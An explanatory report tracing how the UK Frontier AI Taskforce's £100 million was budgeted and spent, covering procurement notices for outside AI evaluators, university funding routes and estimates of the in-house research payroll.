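# How the UK Frontier AI Taskforce spent its £100 million and what reached universities

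## The Taskforce and the ways public money reaches a university

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a British government team that studied the risks of the most advanced AI models. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry for research and digital policy. Ministers funded it with an "initial" £100 million in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. They renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it is still a directorate of DSIT.

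No official breakdown of the Taskforce's £100 million appears to exist, so it is hard to establish where the money went. Universities are the usual recipients of public research money, but they seem to have received little of this sum as grants. The surviving records are easy to misread unless the reader knows what the Taskforce was for, what ministers mean when they announce a sum, and what a university receives through each funding route.

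### From April to November 2023

Ministers first mentioned the Taskforce in March 2023, in an update to the government's review of foreign and security policy. On 24 April, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced start-up funding for the body, then called the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems, like the ones behind ChatGPT, trained on huge volumes of data. Ministers based the Taskforce on the one that had handled COVID-19 vaccines, and it was to report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. They separately promised around £900 million for supercomputers.

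The Taskforce had no chair until 18 June, when ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual survey of AI progress since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research as "a key focus" for the months before the international AI safety summit that Britain was to host that autumn. It also promised the chair delegated authority to make decisions quickly.

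On 7 September ministers changed the Taskforce's name to the Frontier AI Taskforce. Twelve days later they told Parliament, in the written statement *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk "at the frontier of AI", meaning the most capable systems of the day.

The summit, which DSIT also had to pay for, took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced an AI Safety Institute the week before. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records that the Taskforce became that Institute on the second day of the summit. Hogarth stayed on as chair, the research team and advisory board moved with him, and ministers promised yearly funding for the rest of the decade.

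### Three jobs and one sum

In April, ministers presented the Taskforce mainly as a way to develop and use AI, rather than only as a safety body. They said it would invest the money in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and they expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They talked about faster diagnoses, teachers' workloads and national productivity. The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the Taskforce would prioritise safety, but she presented safety largely as the condition for getting businesses and the public to adopt the technology. A month later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP, Scully (2023) still described the £100 million as money for accelerating the UK's capability. The April announcement contained no grant programme and no sum for universities.

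By September the remit had settled into three jobs, set out in the statement to Parliament: to develop safety research, to strengthen UK capability in AI, and to deliver uses of frontier models in the public sector. *Artificial Intelligence* (Camrose, 2023), a minister's written answer of 28 September, described much the same remit and put the use of AI in public services and private firms ahead of the evaluation of risk.

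Hogarth, by contrast, emphasised safety from the start. His June call for recruits, which survives in a forum post titled *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, included the line "We have £100m to spend on AI safety". Seven weeks before the Taskforce ended, Baroness Harding asked him at a hearing of the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry whether it was concentrating on risks rather than opportunities. Hogarth denied it and called the matter "a sequencing challenge". He said that national security risks came first and that work on the opportunities would follow once the team had got to grips with them.

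In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) then counted the whole £100 million as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world", although it had never been announced as a fund for safety research alone. A week later the government split the Taskforce's remit. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Institute would continue the safety research and evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and what harm it could enable), while the Taskforce's other two jobs would "remain in DSIT as policy functions".

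It is unclear what happened to the money when the jobs were separated. On 8 November Emran Mian, the DSIT director general responsible for digital technologies, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry that the government had committed £100 million to the Institute. Taken literally, his answer means that the Institute got the Taskforce's entire sum and that the two other jobs had to be funded from elsewhere in DSIT's budget. But Mian may have been using the headline figure loosely, and some of the £100 million may already have been spent on public service work or kept back to pay for it. The difference affects any claim about the universities' share, because the same grants would make up a larger share of a smaller safety budget.

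The Taskforce's position inside DSIT makes this hard to check. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government" in its first progress report, but added that it followed the same rules as everyone else. DSIT's most senior official was accountable for its spending, which was subject to normal Treasury controls. The Taskforce had no separate accounts, so its spending went into the department's annual accounts. Because it was functionally part of DSIT, its contracts and grants probably carried the department's name too.

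### Announced, budgeted, committed, spent

Four different amounts can all pass for "the £100 million".

Announced funding is the figure in the press release, and it may cover several years. The April announcement gave no dates. In November, Mian said the money was for "this financial year and the next", which in Britain means April 2023 to March 2025, but did not say how much was for each year.

A budget is permission to spend up to a limit in a given year. The Treasury sets ceilings for each department, called Departmental Expenditure Limits. HM Treasury's *Public spending statistics* (2026) describes these limits as firm plans for three or four years. The UK government's *How to understand public sector spending* (2013) divides the limits into a resource part, for day-to-day costs such as staff, and a capital part, for investment. Parliament must also authorise each department's spending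 by voting on documents called Estimates.

A department makes a commitment when it signs something that obliges it to pay later, such as a contract or a grant agreement. It needs the Treasury's consent to do so, though the Treasury often gives it in advance for sums below an agreed limit.

Outturn is what the department actually spent in the year. It can fall well short of the ceiling, so the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, predicts it separately, as its *Do you forecast departmental spending* explains.

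Two rules in HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* (2025) affect how these amounts relate. Budgets follow accruals accounting, so a cost broadly belongs to the year in which the work happens, regardless of the payment date. Departments must also return unspent cash at the end of each financial year, but they can sometimes keep the spending power through an arrangement called budget exchange. To do this, they must give up an expected underspend in good time, and the Treasury must agree to add it to the next year's budget.

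In an invented example, ministers announce £100 million for a two-year programme, and the department budgets £40 million for the first year and £60 million for the second. Hiring is slow, and in the first year the department spends £21 million on staff and small purchases. It also signs a £12 million contract with an outside laboratory, which does £4 million of the work before the year ends. The first-year outturn is £25 million, which leaves £15 million of the budget unused. The Treasury lets the department move £5 million of this into the second year and takes back the other £10 million.

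| £ million (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Moved with Treasury agreement | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Outturn | 25 | 58 | 83 |
| Unspent and given up | 10 | 7 | 17 |

At the end of the first year, three different figures for the programme could all be correct. A minister could say it has £100 million, an official adding up what the department has spent and what it still owes the laboratory would say £33 million, and an auditor would say £25 million.

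In a speech on 26 October 2023, for example, Sunak said that the government had "already invested" £100 million in the Taskforce. Less than two weeks later, Mian described the same sum as money to last until March 2025, so "invested" can only have meant "announced" or, at most, "budgeted".

### Five routes into a university

British universities calculate a "full economic cost" for each research project. This includes direct costs, such as the researcher's salary, and a share of the university's overheads, which are the shared costs of buildings, libraries, computing and administration. One of the main practical differences between the funding routes is how much of this total the funder covers. The terms below are the usual ones, but individual agreements vary a good deal and every term has exceptions.

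The standard route is a grant from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research grants. Ministers may choose a broad theme, but academics propose the projects and other academics judge them. The university normally owns the results, and the researchers publish them. UKRI usually pays 80% of the full economic cost, including overheads, and the university finds the rest elsewhere, so a grant can cost it a little money. Projects typically last three to five years.

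The UKRI route is also slow. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 26 October, Camrose (2023) listed two UKRI programmes that the government had confirmed that March: £117 million for centres that train doctoral students in AI, and £80 million for up to eight research hubs. DSIT (2024), in a letter to the chair of the Lords committee, dated the investment in twelve doctoral centres to October 2023 and the announcement of nine hubs, by then worth £85 million, to February 2024. The centres therefore took about seven months and the hubs about eleven, while the Taskforce lasted a little over six months from its announcement in April. Camrose listed the Taskforce's £100 million separately, so these programmes are not evidence that Taskforce money reached universities.

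A department can also give a grant directly. It sets the aims, picks the recipients, normally through a competition, and can decide how much academic review it wants. The applicant still proposes the work and generally keeps the results, often on condition that the department may use them. The 80% rule has no government-wide equivalent for direct grants. The overheads that can be claimed depend on the grant agreement, and some funders cap them. Direct grants tend to be shorter than UKRI ones because departments are reluctant to promise money beyond their settled budgets. They can be quicker to award, perhaps a few months from call to signature, but only if the department already has staff who know how to run a grant scheme.

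Under a research contract, the department is a customer that sets the question, the deliverables and the deadline. Depending on the contract, the department may own the results or only have a licence to use them. It can also restrict publication, which matters when the work concerns weapons or cyberattacks. The university includes overheads in its price and can charge the full cost or more, so its finance office may prefer a pound of contract income to a pound of grant. The work often lasts months rather than years. Awarding a contract can take months by competition, or weeks if it goes directly to a single supplier.

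When the government wants a person more than a project, it can arrange a secondment. The academic works for the department for a fixed period, often between a few months and two years, and keeps the university job. The department chooses the work and, under most agreements, it or the Crown owns the results. The department reimburses the university for salary, pension and employer's tax, usually with little or nothing for overheads. The university is without a teacher and supervisor during the secondment. If both sides already agree, they can arrange a secondment in weeks.

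An academic's name on a staff list doesn't prove that a secondment took place, though. The Taskforce's first progress report used the term for two people from a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project. It didn't use it for Yarin Gal, the Taskforce's research director, and said only that he would keep his post as associate professor at Oxford. He could have been on secondment, or he could have held a part-time government job alongside his Oxford one, in which case DSIT would have owed Oxford nothing.

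The last route is a capital award, which pays for equipment or a building. (Treasury budgets also class much ordinary research spending, including salaries, as capital, so "capital" in a set of accounts does not always mean equipment or buildings.) The funder chooses the kind of facility and the university that will host it. The researchers who use it bring their own questions and normally keep their own results. The university often owns the equipment, subject to conditions about who may use it. The award covers purchase and installation, but electricity and technicians need separate funding. Choosing a host and buying the equipment can take from a few months to several years, and the obligations last for the life of the equipment.

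This route produces the largest sums linked to a named university, and they are the easiest to misread. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its second progress report that it had helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that would let the Taskforce's own researchers run larger experiments. Under the plans for the Institute, its staff would have priority access to the national computing network that includes Isambard-AI. A university can host such a machine, and be announced as the beneficiary, without receiving any money for its own academics to study AI safety.

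## What contract notices show about the outside evaluators

When DSIT hires an outside organisation, it normally has to publish a notice with the supplier's name and the price. These notices are the most detailed public record of individual purchases by the Taskforce and the early Institute. The thirteen known contracts for AI safety research that began between September 2023 and April 2024 total £3.9 million, or about 4% of the £100 million. None went to a university. Most of that money is in contracts DSIT signed for the Institute after the Taskforce ended.

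### Eleven partners

By the end of October 2023 the Taskforce had 11 "partner organisations", all of them companies or non-profits. It named six in its first progress report in September, added three in an update on the government's website, and announced the last two, Apollo Research and OpenMined, on 30 October.

| Partner | What it was to do | Known contract, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Study risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet | Yes |
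| Faculty | No task in the progress reports | Yes |
| Advai | No task in the progress reports | Yes |
| Gryphon Scientific | No task in the progress reports | Yes, from January 2024 |
| ARC Evals | Assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit | None found |
| Redwood Research | Help with the same risk assessment | None found |
| RAND | Help with the same risk assessment | None found |
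| Apollo Research | Study how humans might lose control of AI systems | None found |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Lend its two co-founders to develop tests of social harms | Unclear |
| Center for AI Safety | Connect the Taskforce with other scientists | Unclear |
| OpenMined | Build technical infrastructure for safety research | Unclear |

Searches for ARC Evals, Redwood, RAND and Apollo found no contract notices from 2023 or 2024. Contracts Finder (2026), a government website for contract notices, lists a £348,959 contract for RAND Europe, but DSIT awarded it in December 2025. The announcements are the only known evidence for the three partners marked "unclear", though a contract may well exist. OpenMined called its arrangement a "strategic partnership", which could mean anything from a paid contract to an exchange of advice.

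There is no known record of the Taskforce paying ARC Evals, which later became METR. The group had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Even a small payment would have been a matter for DSIT's conflict of interest policy, because ARC Evals was then part of the Alignment Research Center, whose co-founder Paul Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board.

The announcements are also a poor guide to when paid work began. Trail of Bits started its first contract more than six weeks before the Taskforce named it as a partner. Gryphon was a partner by October, but its first known contract started the following January.

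### How DSIT hired Faculty

Faculty, a London AI company, received a £487,325 contract for about two months' work, the largest known contract of the Taskforce's lifetime. DSIT published it on both of the government's notice websites, Contracts Finder, which includes fairly small purchases, and Find a Tender, which covers larger ones. Officials using Find a Tender must give a legal ground for skipping a competition.

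DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services*, the Find a Tender notice, describes the work only as "Link to a unique capability Faculty have". DSIT published no list of deliverables with it and named no model or type of risk. Contracts Finder (2023) shows that the contract ran from 5 September to 3 November and includes a link to DSIT's page about the AI safety summit, which closed on 2 November.

Given the summit link, Faculty probably worked on one or more of the ten-minute demonstrations that the Frontier AI Taskforce was preparing for the opening day, though DSIT did not say so. The demonstrations covered misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress, and the Taskforce said that partners were helping with the research behind them.

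In an ordinary competition, a department publishes a call describing the work, suppliers submit bids, and officials score them against published criteria. For Faculty's contract, DSIT published no call and received one bid. It gave 5 September as the closing date, the award date and the start date. Price was the only award criterion, and there was no other bid to compare. DSIT posted the contract on Contracts Finder on 4 October, about halfway through the work, so a rival could not have learned of it there in time to bid.

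DSIT gave Faculty the contract by direct award, meaning without a competition. The Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which governed such purchases at the time, allowed this only in listed circumstances. DSIT relied on regulation 32(2)(b)(ii), which applies when "competition is absent for technical reasons" and only one supplier can do the work. The buyer must also have no reasonable alternative, and must not have ruled out other suppliers by drawing up its requirements too narrowly. DSIT wrote that only Faculty could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", but did not say what they were.

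The same regulations had a separate exception for extreme urgency, but a buyer could use it only when the urgency came from events it had not caused and could not have foreseen. Although the Taskforce had eight weeks left before the summit, the government had chosen the date itself, so the exception would have been hard to justify.

DSIT also filled in the form inconsistently. It selected an option for purchases "outside the scope" of the regulations, then cited the regulations as its authority, although a purchase outside their scope would not need an exemption from them. DSIT repeated this combination in later notices, so it was probably a habit rather than a legal position.

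### Trail of Bits and a possible double count

Trail of Bits, a New York cybersecurity firm, began work before any other known supplier. Its contract for 24 July to 21 August, worth £164,700, was to develop tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence (Contracts Finder, 2023). This contract falls just outside the thirteen. DSIT then awarded the firm £88,000 for 4 to 18 September (Contracts Finder, 2023) and £406,100 for 18 September to 30 October (Contracts Finder, 2023, separate entry).

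The £406,100 probably doesn't include the £88,000, although DSIT described the work in identical words each time. One contract starts on the day the other ends. The title of the larger one, DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), also continues with "Phase 1B, Month 2-3", which suggests that an earlier month had its own contract.

The £406,100 contract is probably separate from the early September one, but the weekly cost leaves some doubt. DSIT paid Trail of Bits about £41,000 a week in the summer and £44,000 a week in early September. If the contracts are separate, the rate then rose to about £68,000. If the £406,100 covered the whole period from 4 September, the rate was about £51,000, which is closer to the earlier rates, but a larger team could explain the rise just as well. If the contracts are not separate, the overall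 total falls from £3.92 million to £3.84 million.

The records also conflict on how DSIT awarded the £406,100 contract. On Contracts Finder, DSIT called it a purchase under a framework, a standing agreement that sets terms in advance so that departments can buy without a full tender each time. On Find a Tender, it used the same sole-supplier ground as for Faculty, which a purchase under a valid framework would not have needed. The signed contract, DSIT's *Framework Award Form*, has the entry "Direct award (under framework terms)", which doesn't quite settle the matter. Either way, Trail of Bits had no competitor, because DSIT received only one tender.

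That form is one of the few documents that an official signed in the name of the Frontier AI Taskforce. DSIT redacted the prices as commercially sensitive, although it had published the total elsewhere.

The last contract from the Taskforce's lifetime went to Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. The notice lists a value of £122,870 for eight weeks from 25 September and describes the work only as research involving "a unique capability Advai have" (Contracts Finder, 2023).

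### The contracts of early 2024

No known contract began between late September and the end of December 2023. Nine began between 1 January and 9 February 2024. Together they are worth £2.8 million, about two and a half times as much as the four from September.

More than a third of the £2.8 million went to Faculty. Contracts Finder (2024) lists a three-month contract for £1,054,475, the largest of the period. It covered models that handle images as well as text, a "jailbreaking pipeline" (a system for getting models to ignore their safety training), spear-phishing (fraudulent email aimed at a particular person), and what DSIT called "bio data obfuscation".

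Two American organisations worked mainly on biology. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy in Maryland, had the vaguest brief, and DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024) gives no detail beyond its title. FutureHouse, a San Francisco non-profit that builds AI for biologists, was to supply "tool-enabled bio evals" (Contracts Finder, 2024), presumably tests of a model's ability in biology when it can use software tools.

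Three more contracts with American companies covered cyberattacks and safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Pattern Labs, a security company, worked on both under DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024). GraySwan AI of Pittsburgh also worked on both, for £128,770, according to Contracts Finder (2024). Trail of Bits returned to test safeguards under DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024). Contracts Finder (2024) lists New Year's Day as both the award date and the start date of that contract, so some dates in these records were probably entered for administrative reasons.

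Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit with an address in San Francisco, had two contracts. One, described in DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks ('evals')* (2024), was for writing the tasks that testers set for AI systems. The other, listed on Contracts Finder (2024), was for forecasting AI developments and their risks.

This money came closest to academia through a contract with Turing Innovations, the trading company of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Under the DSIT contract, titled *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, the company was to supply people who would deliberately try to make models misbehave. DSIT first published the wrong supplier's name and corrected it in April.

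In the table, "sole supplier" means a direct award for which DSIT claimed nobody else could do the work. "Direct award" means the known entry contains no legal ground for the award. Values include known extensions and exclude VAT where DSIT specified it.

| Supplier | Country | Task | Dates | Value (£) | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | US | Cyber evaluations | 4–18 Sept 2023 | 88,000 | Framework |
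| Faculty | UK | Unspecified, linked to summit | 5 Sept–3 Nov 2023 | 487,325 | Sole supplier |
| Trail of Bits | US | Cyber evaluations | 18 Sept–30 Oct 2023 | 406,100 | Framework or sole supplier |
| Advai | UK | Unspecified safety research | 25 Sept–20 Nov 2023 | 122,870 | Direct award |
| Trail of Bits | US | Testing safeguards | 1 Jan–1 Apr 2024 | 255,600 | Sole supplier |
| Rethink Priorities | US | Writing evaluation tasks | 8 Jan–29 Mar 2024 | 232,518 | Sole supplier |
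| Rethink Priorities | US | Forecasting | 8 Jan–28 Mar 2024 | 66,201 | Direct award |
| Faculty | UK | Jailbreaks, biology, phishing, image models | 11 Jan–11 Apr 2024 | 1,054,475 | Direct award |
| Gryphon Scientific | US | Research support | 15 Jan–8 Apr 2024 | 392,487 | Sole supplier |
| GraySwan AI | US | Safeguards, cyber capability | 29 Jan–25 Mar 2024 | 128,770 | Direct award |
| Pattern Labs | US | Cyber evaluations, safeguards | 1 Feb–25 Apr 2024 | 293,151 | Sole supplier |
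| FutureHouse | US | Biology evaluations | 5 Feb–1 Apr 2024 | 235,084 | Sole supplier |
| Turing Innovations | UK | Human red-teaming | 9 Feb–21 May 2024 | 160,750 | Sole supplier |
| Total | | | | 3,923,331 | |

DSIT used the sole-supplier ground for eight of the thirteen contracts, in nearly the same sentence each time, with only the supplier's name changed. This stock wording is weak evidence that no one else could have done the work. In September DSIT said Trail of Bits was the only firm that could develop the cyber evaluations it wanted, and in February it said Pattern Labs was the only one that could do the "Cyber Evaluation" work. Both claims could be true if the tasks were different enough, but outsiders can't check that without the detailed specifications.

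There is no sign that DSIT invited open bids for any of these contracts, so universities may be missing from the table only because officials went straight to organisations they already knew. Their absence doesn't show that they bid and lost, or that they were incapable of the work.

### What the contracts add up to

The £3.92 million total is 3.9% of the £100 million. The four contracts from the Taskforce's lifetime account for £1.1 million of it, or nearly £1.3 million with the earlier Trail of Bits contract. On the known evidence, the Taskforce itself committed little more than 1% of its £100 million to outside evaluators.

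The other £2.8 million counts towards the £100 million only if the Institute inherited the money, as Mian's answer to MPs suggested.

The evaluators' 3.9% is a share of the full £100 million, not of actual spending. The £100 million was supposed to last until March 2025, but the last of these contracts ended in May 2024. If the Taskforce and the Institute had spent, say, £40 million by then, these contracts would make up almost 10% of that spending.

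American suppliers received slightly more than half of the £3.92 million. Faculty received 39%, more than twice as much as Trail of Bits, the next largest supplier. The Taskforce often announced new partners, but it and the early Institute divided their spending unevenly among the 11 organisations listed.

### What the notices leave out

Central government didn't have to publish contracts worth less than about £12,000 on Contracts Finder at the time, so a few days of paid advice from an academic could easily have gone unlisted. Find a Tender has a much higher threshold. The red-teaming contract was originally worth £107,167, according to Contracts Finder (2024), and DSIT put it on Find a Tender only after an extension had raised its value to £160,750.

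Extensions are a second source of error. DSIT raised the price of five of the nine contracts from early 2024, adding about £376,000, and in each case the increase was exactly 50%. Gryphon's contract went from eight weeks to twelve as its price rose from £267,618 to £392,487 (Contracts Finder, 2024). The increase in pounds was slightly under 50% because DSIT had agreed the price in dollars and the exchange rate had moved. The simplest explanation is that the Institute bought another month of work at the same rate. But 50% was also the most that the regulations allowed for several kinds of price increase without a new procurement, so officials may have been extending contracts as far as they could.

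DSIT did not always update every part of an entry. For Pattern Labs, Contracts Finder (2024) has the new value of £293,151 at the top and the old one, £195,434, in the award details at the bottom. For the evaluation tasks from Rethink Priorities, Contracts Finder (2024) has £232,518 at the top and £155,012 in the award details. A total taken from the award details would therefore be too low. DSIT may also have extended some contracts without publishing the extensions. The signed Trail of Bits form allowed for up to four more weeks, and no known record shows whether DSIT used them.

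Some contracts may be hard to find because they are listed under another department's name. Stotles, a commercial database of public contracts, lists two whose titles closely match the Institute's work. One is a £289,800 contract for automated tests of dangerous biological knowledge. The other is a £220,000 contract for a "human uplift study", which normally means an experiment on how much an AI model helps people with a harmful task. Both appear under the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government had broken up in February 2023, partly to create DSIT. They seem to date from around January 2024, but the suppliers are unknown. Adding these two and the July contract for Trail of Bits would bring the total to £4.6 million.

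Other arrangements would produce no contract notice even if money changed hands. DSIT may have reimbursed the Collective Intelligence Project for its two co-founders' secondments, or supported a partner through a grant, which would appear in different records. Departments can also withhold details of contracts that touch on national security, as some of this work did. Some partners may have worked unpaid because access to the Taskforce just before a summit was valuable in itself.

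The amount in a contract notice is a commitment, and the final payment could have been lower if the supplier did less work than planned.

Because of these gaps, £3.9 million is more likely to be too low than too high. But the missing payments would have to total more than five times the known contracts for outside evaluators to account for even a quarter of the £100 million.

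## What staffing records show about the in-house research team

The Taskforce's known contracts with outside evaluators account for only about 4% of the £100 million. There appears to be no official figure for the cost of its in-house research team. Based on known headcounts and advertised salaries, the researchers probably cost no more than about £3.4 million in their first year. Even a deliberately high estimate comes to only £6 million.

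### From one researcher to more than thirty

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes him as the Technology Secretary's AI policy adviser, so he was probably not doing research full time.

The next headcount comes from a parliamentary answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament, in which DSIT said it had 14 researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce and wanted more. The Taskforce used that name only from 7 September to 2 November, so the answer probably dates from those eight weeks.

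Hogarth (2024) wrote in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that the Institute had 23 "technical researchers" on 5 February and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By late May it had more than 30. The Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, says it has more than 100 technical staff.

Much larger numbers from the same months count other people as well.

| Date | Number | Who it counts |
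|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers in DSIT |
| September to early November 2023 | 14 | Researchers in the Taskforce |
| 13 December 2023 | About 120 | Everyone in DSIT's dedicated AI teams |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers in the Institute |
| 19 February 2024 | Roughly 200 | All officials in the Institute and DSIT's AI policy directorate |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | Technical researchers in the Institute |

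The research figures are not perfectly comparable either. "Technical researchers" may include software engineers, whom the Institute was also recruiting. It is also unclear whether the 14 included people on secondment or academics who had kept their university posts. Someone who worked one day a week may have counted the same as someone full-time.

### Why the Taskforce counted years

The Taskforce preferred a different measure, the total number of years its researchers had spent working on frontier AI. The total started at 3, all of them Rajkumar's. The Taskforce reported more than 50 on 7 September and 150 on 30 October. Hogarth later called the measure the team's "core KPI" (key performance indicator) and put it at 168 for January 2024.

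The measure has some merit as a rough guide to expertise, since 14 new graduates would have given the government the same headcount but much less knowledge of how to test a model. It does not indicate cost. A professor with 20 years' experience who works one day a week adds 20 years to the total, as do four full-time engineers with five years each. At the same daily rate, the engineers cost twenty times as much.

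The total also can't be converted into a headcount. In October the Taskforce said it had "tripled the capacity" of its research team in seven weeks. If that meant people, and the 14 researchers were already there in early September, the team would have had 42 by the end of October, well above the 23 it had in February. It seems more likely that "capacity" meant years of experience, which had risen from 50 to 150. The other possibility is that the 14 dates from October, which would imply about five researchers in September.

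On 4 December Camrose told the House of Lords that the government had gone from three years of "PhD-level experience in AI safety" to 150. The Taskforce had used the figure for experience in frontier AI research, which is broader. An engineer who had spent ten years making models more capable would add ten years to the Taskforce's total without having worked on safety.

### What the government offered to pay

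Hogarth's June 2023 call for recruits did not mention pay. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* described two engineering vacancies the Taskforce advertised that autumn, but gave no salary for either. The earliest known salaries come from the Institute's first round of adverts, in about January 2024. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute* listed ten roles that month, from research scientist to head of engineering. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* put the salaries at £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000.

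To pay this much, DSIT added a large allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. The person leading the Institute's work on safeguards, for example, would get a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* calls this a "technical talent allowance" and says staff receive it in their normal pay and can spend it as they like.

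The split makes staff cheaper than their headline salaries suggest, because DSIT pays pension contributions only on the base. DSIT's *UX Engineer*, a 2024 advert for an interface designer, lists an employer contribution of £11,473 on a salary of £85,000. That is 27% of the £42,495 base, whereas 27% of the full salary would have been £22,950.

The Institute also got special permission to hire quickly. Civil servants normally have to win their jobs in open competition, but the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, can allow exceptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says the Institute approached it in 2024 because AI specialists were used to starting a job within about a week of applying. The Commission let the Institute appoint a small number of technical staff without open competition, provided that it interviewed them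 thoroughly and reported back, and later expanded the scheme. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request lists 13 appointments by exception across the department in July 2024 and says many recent ones were technical staff for the Institute. Since this arrangement dates from 2024, it doesn't explain how the Taskforce hired its first 14 researchers.

None of this brought government pay close to that of the leading AI companies. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote. Jade Leung, one of that month's recruits, took "a big pay cut" to leave OpenAI, Perrigo reported in *Jade Leung* (2024). The gap has probably widened since. The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that staff below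 the senior leadership could earn at most £145,000, only £10,000 more than in early 2024, and that many had walked away from packages worth millions of dollars.

Hogarth was unpaid. Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior official, confirmed this to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2023 (*Oral evidence*, 2023). She said he had also agreed to give up all his investments related to the Taskforce's work, at their value on the day of his appointment, and that this had cost him a significant amount.

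### An upper estimate of the research payroll

The first year's research pay is roughly the average number of researchers multiplied by the average cost of each. Neither figure is on record, so this estimate uses assumptions, most of which raise the total.

The estimate assumes that every researcher was paid at the top of the scale in DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)*, a job advert from June 2024. It also assumes that the Taskforce used the same scale in 2023, for which there is no direct evidence. It uses the advert's pension rate of 27% and assumes that national insurance, the payroll tax on employers, was 13.8% of pay above £9,100.

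| Annual cost of one researcher | £ |
|---|---|
| Base salary | 68,770 |
| Technical allowance | 66,230 |
| Employer's pension contribution | 18,568 |
| Employer's national insurance | 17,374 |
| Total | 170,942 |

The headcount estimate covers the year from Hogarth's appointment on 18 June 2023 to 18 June 2024. It starts with one researcher and assumes 14 by 7 September, the earliest likely date for that figure. It then uses 23 for 5 February and 30 from late May onwards, with steady growth between these points. It counts everyone as full time. The average is just over 19, rounded up to 20.

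Twenty researchers at £170,942 each would have cost £3.4 million, or 3.4% of the £100 million. If each had earned £85,000, the cost would have been about £2.1 million.

"More than 30" could mean 35, and hiring may not have been steady. But even 35 full-time researchers, all on top pay from the team's first day, would have cost just under £6 million.

Some people may have earned more than the advertised maximum. The government's *Senior Pay Guidance 2023* did not cap pay, although it required more scrutiny above certain thresholds. Paying five research leaders twice the advertised maximum would add about £0.8 million to the estimate. The estimate also leaves out recruitment costs, offices, equipment and any freelance researchers whom DSIT paid by invoice. Those costs could be significant for a new team, but they would have to be several times larger than the salaries to change the overall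 conclusion.

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, another government AI team, builds tools for public services and offers a rough comparison. Fudzilla's *UK's AI ‘hit squad’ can't hire enough staff* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the incubator spent £3.7 million on salaries in 2024–25 and had 46 staff that June. It used less than half of its £12 million budget, mainly because of recruitment delays. Its staff did different work from the Taskforce's researchers and probably had different pay, but the figures suggest that salaries for a technical team of this size come to a few million pounds a year.

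The sums are smaller still for the Taskforce's own lifetime. If all 23 researchers reported in February had worked there for the full 137 days from Hogarth's appointment until the Taskforce ended, their pay would have come to about £1.5 million. The real figure was probably well under £1 million, less than the nearly £1.3 million in known contracts with outside evaluators over the same period. Contracts were an expensive way to get people quickly. Faculty's £487,325 for two months would have paid for almost three researchers for a year, even at the top rate.

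However, the £100 million was meant to last until March 2025, so a single year's pay understates what the researchers could have cost. If the Institute had reached 60 researchers, the top of its target range, by the end of 2024 and kept them all on maximum pay, the total from June 2023 to March 2025 would have been about £10 million, a tenth of the budget.

### The officials who ran it

The research team depended on civil servants who handled hiring, contracts, security and relations with the AI companies. Their director, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street, where he had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, he had previously led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, and teams working on Brexit. The Taskforce also needed its own specialists, and Munby told MPs that DSIT had set up a dedicated group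 to check recruits for conflicts of interest.

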